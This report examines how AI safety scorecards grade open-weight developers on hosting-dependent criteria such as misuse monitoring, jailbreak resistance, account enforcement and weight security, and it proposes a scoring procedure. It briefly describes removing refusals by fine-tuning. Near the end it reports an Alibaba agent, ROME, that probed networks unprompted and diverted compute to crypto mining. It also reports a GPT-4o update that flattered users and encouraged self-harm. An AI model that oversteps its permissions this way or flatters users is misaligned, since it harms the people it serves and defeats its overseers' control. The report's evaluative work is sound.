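# Scoring open-weight AI developers on safety criteria that do not apply to them

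## Why some safety criteria stop working once weights are public

An AI safety scorecard grades the companies that build AI models on a common list of questions about how they test, guard and supervise those models. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Some questions on lists of this kind make sense only for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and gives people remote access. Several developers instead publish the model itself for anyone to download. These developers can't monitor the downloaded copies for misuse, but the scorer still has to enter something for a question about monitoring.

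### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model and modify it. Developers of leading models spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce their weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written jointly by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the weights afterwards costs very little.

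An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about its use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the common label "open source" usually overstates how open these models are, because many developers withhold the training data or the full code. For safety criteria, the missing data and code matter less than the weights, which are enough on their own to run and modify the model.

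A hosted model runs on servers operated by its developer or the developer's partner. Users send prompts through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model) and receive answers, but they never have a copy of the model.

Some hosts offer intermediate arrangements, such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) while the weights stay on the host's machines. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the decisive line after all such arrangements, at the point where the public can download the weights. Before that point, a developer can update its safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage patterns or shut the system down. Afterward, it can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model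 (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a similar list, adding rate limits and the investigation of abuse, and specifies that the developer loses each control with respect to that copy. A company that publishes its weights and also runs the same model on its own servers keeps its controls there.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was soon being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. Had testers found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it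 could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that OpenAI would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. OpenAI also does not serve these models in its API or in ChatGPT, so people use them without going through its servers.

Developers and platforms still have a little control once weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a model spreads more slowly if a developer or platform stops offering the download. This hinders casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep using and sharing it.

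### Four criteria that rely on hosting

A scorecard criterion is hosting-dependent if a developer can meet it only while controlling access to the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in a general risk framework when they adapted it to open-weight models. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer that publishes weights. The general framework relied on three tools for models of intermediate risk: identity checks on customers, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All three require control of the interface between user and model.

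API misuse monitoring is the clearest example. It is meant to catch people who use a model for harm early enough to stop them, and to learn how they do it. When a developer hosts a model, requests reach its servers, software screens the requests and replies, and staff investigate the accounts behind suspicious patterns. When someone runs a downloaded copy on another machine, the developer sees none of the requests, however good its monitoring team is. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers can then neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace a particular misuse to its source. They suggest indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems and technical monitoring of modified versions that people post publicly, but they concede that these do not close the gap.

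Jailbreak resistance is a harder case. Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get a model past its safeguards, so that it gives, say, instructions for building a weapon. For a hosted model, a scorer tests how often jailbreaks succeed against the service the public uses. The safety purpose is to keep harmful output from people who are trying to get it. The host trains the model to refuse, screens prompts and answers with filters, and can patch the service for everybody at once when someone finds a new trick.

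Publication affects these defences differently. Casper and colleagues think filters are well worth releasing alongside open weights, but a user who runs the model can trivially switch them off. Patches reach only the people who choose to install them. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it is published with them, but fine-tuning can undo it. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that an attacker can even prompt the model to write them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that, before publishing its Inkling models, the company fine-tuned variants that complied with harmful requests, to see what an attacker could obtain. In the company's own tests, the variants gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models already offered. It still concluded that refusals cannot count as a durable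 safeguard once weights are open.

A jailbreak test of an open-weight model still measures how the model behaves as downloaded when the user only writes prompts. Many users do only that, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for them to download. Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. The score therefore supports a weaker conclusion about harm than the same score would for a hosted model. How much weaker is open to argument, because the safeguards on hosted models can fail too. Customers have used hosted fine-tuning services to override guardrails, and attackers still often get past the safeguards of hosted systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

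Under usage-based enforcement, a developer publishes an acceptable use policy and limits, suspends or closes the accounts of people who break it, so that known abusers cannot continue. This works for hosted models because users need an account to reach them. Once the weights are public, people can run the model without an account, so the developer has none to close. It can still try to enforce its licence, but it often cannot identify the people who break it. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose licence forbade military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions also tend to disappear as people modify a model and upload the new version.

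Whether a criterion applies to an open-weight model can depend on its wording. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a usage policy, so it meets a criterion that requires developers to have one. But a criterion that requires developers to suspend accounts for breaking the policy does not apply, because people can run gpt-oss without an OpenAI account.

Weight security is another criterion that stops working once weights are public, because an attacker can download what they would otherwise have had to steal. A developer of a closed model guards its weights because a thief could remove the safeguards and run the model without any supervision. The possible thieves range from amateur hackers to states, and the defences include protected hardware, facilities and software, along with checks on insiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats theft as a serious worry, although its experts knew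 of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. It also describes the risks from stolen weights as similar to those from open ones. Publication takes away the means of monitoring, jailbreak resistance and enforcement, but their purpose remains because somebody may still misuse the model. Weight security loses its purpose as well, because the developer has deliberately given up the secret. The worry behind the criterion then applies to the earlier decision whether to publish at all. The criterion still applies to weights that the developer has not yet published.

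### How a rubric becomes a score

To calculate a total score, the scorer gives each criterion a number of points, sometimes multiplies them by a factor for importance, adds them up, and divides by the maximum number of points available (the denominator). With some rubrics, the scorer groups the criteria into domains, calculates a percentage for each, and averages the percentages.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth ten points each, and four of them are the hosting-dependent criteria above. Developer H hosts its model, while Developer O publishes its weights and hosts nothing.

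| Domain | Criteria | Denominator | Developer H | Developer O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 4 | 40 | 28 | blank |
| Testing and disclosure | 6 | 60 | 36 | 42 |

Developer H has a pooled total of 64 out of 100 points. Averaging its scores in the two domains, 70% and 60%, gives 65%. The results are close, but the four criteria on deployment safeguards make up 40% of the pooled total and 50% of the domain average. Developer O scores higher than H on everything the scorer could mark, but its pooled total could be anywhere from 42 to 82, depending on how the blank cells are filled.

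Real scorecards are less mechanical. For the AI Safety Index, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes it, seven outside reviewers assigned grades across 37 indicators (the index's word for criteria). They relied largely on public documents and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey of the companies. Letter grades have numerical values, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The safety frameworks domain has four indicators, while information sharing has ten. If a scorer counted all six domains equally, and the indicators within each domain equally, one indicator on safety frameworks would affect the overall grade as much as two and a half on information sharing. The domain a hosting-dependent criterion belongs to can therefore matter as much as the number of such criteria.

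### Reading the blank cell

Scorers may disagree about the cell that asks whether Developer O monitors its API for misuse. One may mark it as a failure, because nobody is watching what people do with the model and O caused that by choosing to publish the weights. Another may consider the question irrelevant, because O has no server to monitor. A third may think the question is badly worded and should ask whether O has done anything to limit misuse. That version could cover steps open to O, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data or testing before release what an attacker could do with the weights.

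All three readings start from the same facts about O but differ on what the criterion is for. It could record how much protection exists, assess how well the developer has used the means it has, or test whether the developer pursues a certain aim at all.

The scorer also has to know why the cell is blank. A criterion is not applicable when the developer could not meet it by any action, given how it has released the model. That differs from a criterion the developer could have met but did not, one that nobody has measured, and one on which the company has kept silent. Mistral, a French developer of open models, came last of the nine companies in the July 2026 index. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, reports the company's response that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral had also left the institute's survey unanswered,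 as had xAI and two other companies that publish open models, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A low grade for Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek could come from questions that do not fit, from silence or from weak safety work, and the ranking does not distinguish between these causes.

A scorer who decides that a criterion does not apply can handle it in four ways. Scoring it zero treats it as unmet and keeps it in the denominator. Excluding it removes it from both the developer's points and the denominator. Giving full credit treats it as met. Replacing it means scoring the developer on another criterion that serves the same safety purpose by means available to an open-weight developer.

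## How published scorecards treat these criteria now

Two published scorecards, the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, cover enough open-weight and closed developers to show how criteria that do not fit a company are treated. Neither has a general rule for criteria that a developer cannot meet because it has published its weights. In the AI Safety Index, each reviewer decides alone how to treat such a criterion. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have run since 2023, measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on). Every company faces the same 100 questions and receives a score out of 100, although the scorers sometimes award a point to a company that explains why it cannot answer.

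### How reviewers grade in the AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June and arranged it in six grading sheets, one per domain. The reviewers read the evidence on every indicator, then gave each company one letter grade for the whole domain instead of scoring indicators separately. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get each company's domain scores, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

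The institute asks reviewers to grade every firm on a sheet that has no entry for "not applicable". A reviewer who thinks an indicator makes no sense for a company that publishes its weights can disregard it, hold it against the company or give the company the benefit of the doubt. The letter grade does not show which the reviewer chose, and readers cannot find out because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

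The wording of the grading scales tends to favour treating a blank cell as missing protection. In the Current Harms domain, an A means no meaningful safety failures and strong resilience to attack, while an F means widespread failures, minimal or ineffective safeguards and uncontrolled serious harms. Neither description mentions whether the developer had the means to provide protection. A reviewer who follows the scale closely will therefore mark down an open-weight developer for safeguards that users can remove, whatever else the developer did.

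The institute has dealt with a similar comparability problem for Chinese companies, which make fewer voluntary safety commitments than American ones, partly because they are regulated through other channels. The sheets therefore include a guide to Chinese law for reviewers who do not know it. The methodology describes no equivalent guide to open-weight release.

Reviewers have also disagreed about what missing evidence means. In the governance and accountability domain, some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at these companies. All three received an F. Governance does not depend on hosting, but reviewers would disagree in the same way over a criterion on misuse monitoring, and in both cases the averaged grade does not show the disagreement.

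One blank cell in the index did affect a reported average. The sheets average each model's results on six safety benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, on which lower scores are better. Alibaba's model has no result on the benchmark that measures how well AI agents withstand attacks. Its reported average, 56.32, is the mean of the other five, so the calculation excluded the missing result. Five of the seven companies with a result on that benchmark scored worse than 56.32 on it, and a similar score would have worsened Alibaba's average. Alibaba's hosted model could have taken the test, so exclusion treated an unmeasured criterion as if it were inapplicable.

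### Published weights as a fault and as a benefit

The indicator that deals most directly with open weights, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", concerns whether a company stops people from removing a model's safety measures by training it further. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes between letting customers fine-tune a model on the company's platform, where its core safety filters stay on, and releasing the weights, which lets users disable all protections unless the model has safeguards built to resist tampering.

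For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the sheet records that the company has released the full weights of its frontier model (its most capable one) without tamper-resistant safeguards. It records the frontier weights of the other six as protected, although all of them except Anthropic have released weights of older or less capable models. The sheet notes that the released models of Meta, xAI and Alibaba lack tamper-resistant safeguards, but it does not note this for OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma. Nothing indicates that either of those families has such safeguards, and OpenAI's own warning suggests that gpt-oss does not. Reviewers who relied on the sheet alone could have formed a better impression of OpenAI and Google than the facts support.

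The criterion formally applies to open-weight developers, because they could meet it by releasing a model whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. The sheet lists no company that has done so, and in practice the indicator penalizes developers for publishing weights at all.

If a company has published nothing about fine-tuning or weight release for its frontier models, the institute also assumes that neither the weights nor fine-tuning is publicly accessible. This is reasonable for weights, which a company can hardly publish in secret, but less so for hosted fine-tuning, which a company might offer to a few business customers without announcing it. The rule is unusual because on most indicators a company that discloses nothing gives the reviewers no reason for a good grade, while on this one it is treated the same as a company that has protected its model.

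Open weights help a company on another indicator in the same domain, "User Privacy," which covers whether a company trains on its users' conversations by default and whether users can run its most powerful model privately. Users can run DeepSeek's and Z.ai's frontier models privately because anyone can install the weights on their own machines. A hospital that does so sends no patient records to either company. Both companies do less well on the training criterion, since they train by default on what people type into their hosted services.

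The decision to publish the weights counts against DeepSeek in one row and for it in another, two pages later. Private hosting protects the user's data, but it also lets the user remove the safeguards. Because each reviewer decided how much each row counted, one may have let the two rows cancel out while another counted only the risk.

The fine-tuning indicator can have only a small effect on the final score. If a reviewer counted all nine indicators in the domain equally, it would make up one fifty-fourth of the overall grade. Raising it from the lowest score to the highest would add about 0.08 to an overall grade that runs to 4.3. That is more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, but far less than the gap between either company and the leaders. The indicator's share was slightly larger in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, which had seven indicators in this domain.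 The institute has since added one on safety incidents and one on military use.

For watermarking, in the same domain, the sheet gives open-weight developers credit that may not extend to the downloaded model. A watermark marks content as AI-generated so that others can detect it. The sheet marks DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba "yes" because a Chinese national standard requires AI providers to label what their systems generate. Those duties apply to companies that provide a service, so the credit describes DeepSeek's own app. When someone runs DeepSeek's weights at home, no provider is there to attach the label. Google's "yes" is for SynthID, a tool that builds a pattern into text by influencing which words the model picks as it writes. Because this also happens while the model is running, a user in control of a downloaded model could leave it out.

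### Jailbreaks, monitoring and weight security in the same index

The reviewers had jailbreak results for open-weight and hosted models side by side. The HarmBench test in Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark measures jailbreak resistance from 0 to 1. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models each scored 0.99, and Anthropic's scored 0.94. Among the companies that release their frontier weights, Z.ai scored 0.80, DeepSeek 0.68 and Mistral 0.47. The scores are not adjusted for the possibility that a user removes the model's refusals.

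This treatment can favour open-weight developers. Another Stanford benchmark measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests across 314 categories of risk. Z.ai's model scored 0.94, the highest of the eight tested and just ahead of OpenAI's at 0.93. The result is fair for ordinary prompts but does not cover users who fine-tune the refusals away, which the index covers only in the separate fine-tuning indicator.

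API misuse monitoring has no indicator of its own. Reviewers could still consider it under the safety frameworks domain, where one indicator covers safeguards during deployment and continuous monitoring. The institute also lists OpenAI's regular reports on disrupting malicious use among the company's progress highlights. A company whose model runs only on other people's machines has nothing comparable to report.

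The new indicator on safety incidents also depends on monitoring, but its effect is harder to predict. Anthropic's entries include a case from September 2025 in which the company detected suspicious activity in its coding tool and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. The group had tried to infiltrate roughly thirty targets and succeeded with a few. Anthropic could discover this because the group used its servers. If the group had used downloaded weights, the model's developer would probably never have known, and the incident would be missing from its record. The indicator covers the company's response as well as the harm, so a reviewer could credit Anthropic for catching the campaign, but a reviewer who only counts incidents would favor developers that cannot detect them.

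The institute does not assess weight security, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their frontier models. Reviewers still partly consider weight security when they assess safety frameworks, the published documents in which companies say how they will manage severe risks. They credited Google DeepMind, for example, for linking its framework to the security levels of RAND, a US research organisation, which describe how strong an attacker a developer's defences could withstand. Leaving out the criterion therefore only partly spares open-weight developers a test that has lost its purpose for them, and hosted developers can still get some credit for guarding their weights well.

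Open-weight developers' low grades come mostly from other criteria. Z.ai's best grade was a C- in Current Harms, the domain that contains the fine-tuning indicator and the jailbreak results. That was level with Alibaba and ahead of Meta and xAI, and all three of those companies keep their frontier weights protected. Z.ai's other grades were a D, a D- and three Fs. DeepSeek's D- in Current Harms is tied for its best grade, and reviewers marked both DeepSeek and Mistral down in that domain for weak benchmark results. The institute's summary of the reviewers' comments on Current Harms covers benchmarks, incidents and military contracts, but not published weights.

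Any developer could meet several of the criteria that lowered these companies' scores. Z.ai said in its survey response that it had commissioned no external safety testing before releasing its model. A company that intends to publish its weights can arrange such testing, and has more reason to than most because it cannot withdraw the model later. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral also have no published safety framework. Alibaba has none either, and it keeps its best model on its own servers, so publishing weights does not explain the omission. The index is therefore weaker evidence than its ranking might suggest that open developers fail because they are scored on the wrong criteria. The ranking is also a poor test of that claim because nobody outside the panel knows how much weight each reviewer gave to any indicator.

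### One hundred questions for everybody in the transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models. Five of these models had open weights, and the companies offered the other eight through an API. Each indicator is a question about disclosure worth one point. Two team members scored every answer separately, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their scores, and gained almost ten points on average by correcting or adding to their disclosures.

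The index gives every company a total out of 100. If a question does not apply to a developer and earns no point, the denominator stays at 100, so the criterion is in effect scored zero. But the index scores transparency, so a developer that cannot enforce its usage policy on downloaded copies may still be able to explain how it tries. Some criteria that depend on hosting therefore become answerable when a scorer asks for disclosure.

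Developers earn one point directly for openly releasing a model's weights, but they gain more points indirectly. Four indicators cover basic information, such as the model's size and architecture, much of which anyone with the files can see. The open-weight developers earned 80% of those points, and the others earned 12.5%.

The question on weight security covers the measures a developer uses to prevent theft or unauthorised release of its weights. Eight of the 13 companies earned the point. The scores for this group of indicators show that they included IBM and AI21 Labs, although both openly release the weights of the model being scored. The other three open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, did not earn it. The definition makes no exception for weights that are already public. An open-weight developer could presumably answer by describing how it protects a model before release,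 when weight security still has a purpose. But a company that left the question blank because it seemed irrelevant would score the same as a hosted developer that had been careless or secretive.

Five of the index's indicators cover acceptable use policies, and every company earned the two on which users and uses are allowed. Meta earned only those, missing the two for disclosing how and how often a company enforces its policy. IBM and AI21 Labs each earned four, including at least one of the enforcement points. Anthropic, which hosts its model, was the only company to earn all five. Developers that publish weights can still earn the enforcement points, because these are awarded for describing enforcement, whether or not it reaches downloaded copies.

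Three of the five indicators on usage data require information that developers of downloaded models often do not have: how much people use the model, for what purposes and in which countries. The indicator on countries covers all downstream use, including uses that the developer cannot observe. The index is inconsistent on this point, because a separate indicator on how usage divides between consumers and businesses, in the group on the model's impact, covers only distribution channels "for which the developer has usage data". An open-weight developer can therefore answer it for its own service and leave out downloads.

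In 2025, after discussions with companies, Wan and colleagues added a rule for some gaps of this kind. A developer can earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the party that holds it. For example, a developer that trains its model in a rented data centre and depends on the cloud company for figures on energy use gets the point if it says so and names the company. The scorers generally also award a point when a contract forbids disclosure, if the developer is clear about the contract.

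The rule has already affected scores for usage data. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack information on how intensively their customers use the models. IBM earned four of the five points, and Writer earned all five. No company published detailed statistics on the amount of usage, so at least one of Writer's points must have come from explaining the gap. Writer's model is available through an API, so the rule does not favour open weights as such. It most helps companies with a limited set of identifiable customers.

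The rule suits mass downloads badly because no single party holds the usage data. Hugging Face can count downloads of a DeepSeek model, but it cannot see the prompts that people send to copies on their own computers. DeepSeek could say that its users hold the information, but the scorers would then have to decide whether "our users" names a party. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta earned no points on usage data. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not submitted reports, so the research team compiled their answers from public documents. Neither company explained what information it lacked, so neither could benefit from the rule. Meta did submit a report, so submitting one was not enough to earn points.

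Of the four options for a criterion that does not apply, this rule is closest to full credit, but the credit is conditional. The condition makes sense in a transparency index, because a reader who learns who holds the figures knows where to ask. The same condition would be much harder to defend in a safety index, because a developer's honest statement that nobody monitors its downloaded model is useful to the public but does not make the model safer.

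### Open and hosted developers in the transparency results

Open-weight developers averaged about 50 points overall, against about 35 for the eight hosted developers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The other three open-weight developers averaged 30, below the hosted group, with DeepSeek on 32 and Alibaba on 26. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says that openness correlates with transparency but is not sufficient for it.

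The project's website also reports that the open-weight group leads in all three of the index's broad domains, which cover how the model is made, the model itself and its use after release. The finer breakdown in Wan and colleagues' paper is more mixed. The table below shows each group's average of the percentages they publish for each company.

| Group of indicators | Number of indicators | Five open-weight developers | Eight hosted developers |
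|---|---|---|---|
| Model information | 4 | 80% | 12.5% |
| Data acquisition | 12 | 52% | 18% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 40% | 45% |
| Usage data | 5 | 20% | 27.5% |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 64% | 72.5% |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 32% | 40% |
| Downstream mitigations | 5 | 64% | 82.5% |

The open-weight developers score much higher on how they built the model and what it consists of. They score lower in all five groups that concern safeguards, monitoring and use, which contain most of the questions that depend on hosting. Across those 27 indicators, they trail the hosted developers by about two and a half points on average. That gap is small beside their overall lead of 15 points, but a scorecard made up only of such questions would put the hosted developers ahead.

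The breakdown also casts some doubt on the claim about all three domains. It covers 33 of the 36 indicators on use after release, and on those, hosted developers average 16.4 points and open-weight developers average 15.8. Any open-weight lead in that domain would have to come from the other three indicators, which cover accountability.

Hosting may not be the cause of the difference. The groups are small, so one company can move a group's average a long way. IBM earned four of the open-weight group's five usage-data points. The type of customer matters as well. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and one of them does not publish its weights. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba also score badly on many questions unrelated to hosting, such as whether they evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results.

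When the index began, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) raised a version of this problem, arguing that the first edition misrepresented what it measured and in effect rewarded good commercial documentation. Their criticism cannot be applied unchanged to the 2025 edition, which kept only nine of the 100 indicators intact. But Wan and colleagues added a new group of indicators on post-deployment monitoring and mostly new questions on usage data. These are sensible things to ask of a company that runs a service, but they also increase the number of points that are easier for such a company to earn.

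### Ratings of frameworks, research and promises

Three narrower efforts cover some of the same topics. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, ranks companies' public safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, but its own reviewers did the scoring. The four indicators cover how a company identifies risks, how it turns them into measurable thresholds, how it treats them and who is responsible.

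Any developer can write a framework, so publishing weights doesn't excuse a developer from having one. But the indicator on treating risks covers containment, safeguards during deployment and monitoring throughout a model's life. An open-weight developer can contain a model until release, but after that some of those measures stop working on the copies that people have downloaded. A framework modelled on a hosted company's would therefore include commitments that the developer cannot keep. If reviewers mark down a framework for honestly leaving them out, the developer has a reason to include them anyway.

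AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that he last updated in September 2025, evaluated in technical detail how leading companies work to avert catastrophic risks. The institute uses the project's record of the companies' published safety research, and has added later work and companies that the project did not cover. A company can publish safety research however it releases its models, so this criterion is among the least affected by the problem.

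The third effort is a study by Wang and colleagues of companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which included one on the security of model weights. Wan and colleagues report that this commitment had the least evidence of compliance. Of the 16 signatories, 11 had made nothing public about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues compare this with their own finding a year later that eight of 13 companies disclosed measures to secure model weights, and they attribute the improvement partly to companies disclosing more for the index. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of companies.

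It is hard to judge any company's weight security from public evidence, because a developer may protect its weights well and see no benefit in describing how. An open-weight signatory may also be silent because it no longer treats its published weights as something to protect, though it still guards the ones it has not released. A count of companies with no public evidence does not separate these cases.

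The table sets out how each scorecard handles the criteria discussed here and which developers benefit.

| Scorecard | Criterion | Rule | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Protection from fine-tuning | Sheet records released weights without tamper-resistant safeguards; silence counts as no public access | Hosted developers, including silent ones |
| Future of Life Institute | User privacy | Weights available for private hosting count in favour | Open-weight developers |
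| Future of Life Institute | Jailbreak resistance | Same benchmarks for all, with no adjustment for removable refusals | Open-weight developers whose models refuse well as released |
| Future of Life Institute | Weight security | No direct assessment, for lack of public evidence | Developers with weak or no protection, though good frameworks can still earn credit |
| Wan and colleagues | Open weights | One point for release | Open-weight developers |
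| Wan and colleagues | Theft prevention | One point for disclosing measures, with no stated exception for public weights | Mostly hosted developers: six of eight earned it, against two of five open-weight ones |
| Wan and colleagues | Usage data | One point per disclosure, or for naming who holds the missing information | Developers with identifiable business customers |
| Wan and colleagues | Policy enforcement | Points for disclosing the process and its frequency | Developers that describe their enforcement, whether or not it reaches downloads |
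| SaferAI | Safety framework | Rating of the published document | Developers that have published one |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety research | Record of published work, no longer updated | Developers that publish research, however they release models |
| Wang and colleagues | Weight security commitment | Search for public evidence of compliance | Developers that describe their security publicly |

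## Deciding whether a criterion applies to a developer

Since neither index has a rule for criteria that a developer cannot meet, a scorer needs a procedure that two people could follow to the same answer. The procedure below has five steps: finding out why the cell is blank, deciding what to grade, asking whether the developer could have met the criterion, asking whether it applied before release, and writing down the reason. Most criteria that look inapplicable to an open-weight developer apply to some part of its work.

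### Step 1: find out why the cell is blank

A cell can be blank for four reasons, and a question identifies each one. Three of the examples come from evidence the Future of Life Institute gathered for its July 2026 index.

| State | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Given how the developer released the model, could it have done anything to meet the criterion? | OpenAI cannot close the account of somebody who runs gpt-oss at home |
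| Failed | Is there evidence that the developer did not do what the criterion requires? | xAI pays outsiders for reports of security flaws but excludes model behaviour and AI safety from the programme |
| Unmeasured | Could somebody run the test, and has nobody done so? | The institute found no HELM Safety result for Meta's Muse Spark |
| Undisclosed | Does the developer know the answer without having published it? | Mistral did not return the survey, which covers plans for responding to incidents |

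The scorer should first decide whether a criterion applies to the developer. A developer that says nothing about monitoring its own app is withholding an answer, but it has nothing to report about monitoring downloaded copies of its model.

The label in a scoresheet cell does not reliably show whether a criterion applies to a developer. For example, the institute's tables use "N/A" for Alibaba's missing benchmark result and for Mistral's lack of an earlier grade. Neither entry means that a criterion does not apply to the company.

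Failure and non-disclosure are the hardest pair to tell apart. The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It helps to ask whether meeting the criterion would leave a public trace. The institute identified no public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults, at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Outsiders can't take part in a programme they can't find, so a scorer can fairly count a criterion that requires a public programme as unmet. Misuse monitoring happens inside the company, so a company that doesn't mention it may still be doing it. The accurate entry is "undisclosed", even if the scorer then gives a low mark for not disclosing.

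Some companies will call a criterion inapplicable to avoid a bad mark, so the scorer should accept only a reason that anybody can check, such as the weights being on Hugging Face. Mistral's complaint that the index does not suit its approach to developing models would not be enough, because it does not include a specific criterion or a reason the company cannot meet it.

### Step 2: decide what to grade

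A scorer can grade a company, its flagship model (usually the most capable one it offers) or a release channel, which is a way to access a model, such as the developer's app, its API or a download. Some criteria fit only one of these. A whistleblowing policy applies to the company, a jailbreak score to one version of one model, and account enforcement to a channel.

Published scorecards mix the three. The institute assesses governance for the company and dangerous-capability testing for the flagship, while its evidence on privacy mostly concerns the consumer apps. The flagship model also differs between sheets. The institute took its HELM results from Grok 4.3, GLM 5.1 and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, but its fine-tuning entries list Grok 4.2, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max. This does not matter as long as a company releases successive versions in the same way. If it published the weights of one version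 and withheld the next, a scorer could take the release status from one model and the test result from the other.

Criteria that depend on hosting are most usefully applied to each distribution channel separately. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all publish the weights of their flagship models, but they also run their own services. The institute records that DeepSeek announced temporary limits on new registrations because of cyberattacks, so DeepSeek evidently controls who can open an account. A scorer can reasonably ask each of these companies whether it monitors its own service for misuse and closes abusers' accounts.

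Other firms may run the published weights on their own servers and sell access. Such a firm can monitor its customers, but the developer cannot unless an agreement with the firm gives it some control over monitoring. Without such an agreement, a criterion on monitoring these customers applies to the host and not to the developer.

When a developer offers a model both through its own API and as a download, it is better to score the API on its merits, enter "not applicable" for the download, and show both. Combining them into one score is harder because an open-weight developer usually doesn't know how much its model is used on other people's machines, and without that figure the scorer has no sound basis for an average. If a developer monitors its API very well but nearly everyone uses the download, full marks for monitoring would misleadingly suggest that most use is monitored.

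### Step 3: ask whether the developer could have met the criterion

When asking whether a developer could have met a criterion, the scorer should treat the decision to publish the model's weights as fixed. Any developer could have kept control of its model by not publishing it, so if that counted as an available action, criteria that depend on hosting the model would apply to every developer. The release decision should still be scored, but under a criterion on how the developer assessed the risks before publishing. Otherwise the scorer counts the same decision again in every criterion that publication affects.

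Whether a criterion applies often depends on its wording. A developer that hosts nothing can do nothing to meet "monitors API traffic for misuse". It can do something towards "looks for misuse of its models", such as taking reports from users, so that criterion applies even though the developer will find less misuse than a host would. A scorer who shortens both to "monitoring" in a column heading may mistake the second for the first.

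Scorers also have to distinguish impossible criteria from very difficult ones. A developer cannot suspend an account that does not exist, but building safeguards that survive fine-tuning is a research problem. The institute's indicator on fine-tuning therefore applies to open-weight developers, and those without such safeguards fail it, even though nobody on the sheet has succeeded. If scorers excused developers from whatever is currently too difficult, they would have to excuse hosted developers as well. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, the best grade in July 2026 was a D+, and the institute still graded all nine companies.

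### Step 4: ask whether the criterion applied before release

Every open-weight model is closed before release. While the developer trains and tests it, the weights exist only on machines the developer controls, and someone could steal them. Staff and outside testers may already be using the model. The developer can still use most of the controls that it loses once it publishes the weights.

The institute describes a case at Alibaba that shows why this period matters. While Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME, the agent began probing internal networks without being told to. It opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged the traffic before the research team noticed anything. A criterion on monitoring models inside the company would apply whether or not Alibaba later published ROME's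 weights.

A developer that publishes its weights still has other things to protect, including its next model. According to the institute, hackers took 450 repositories containing Mistral's source code and training data. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

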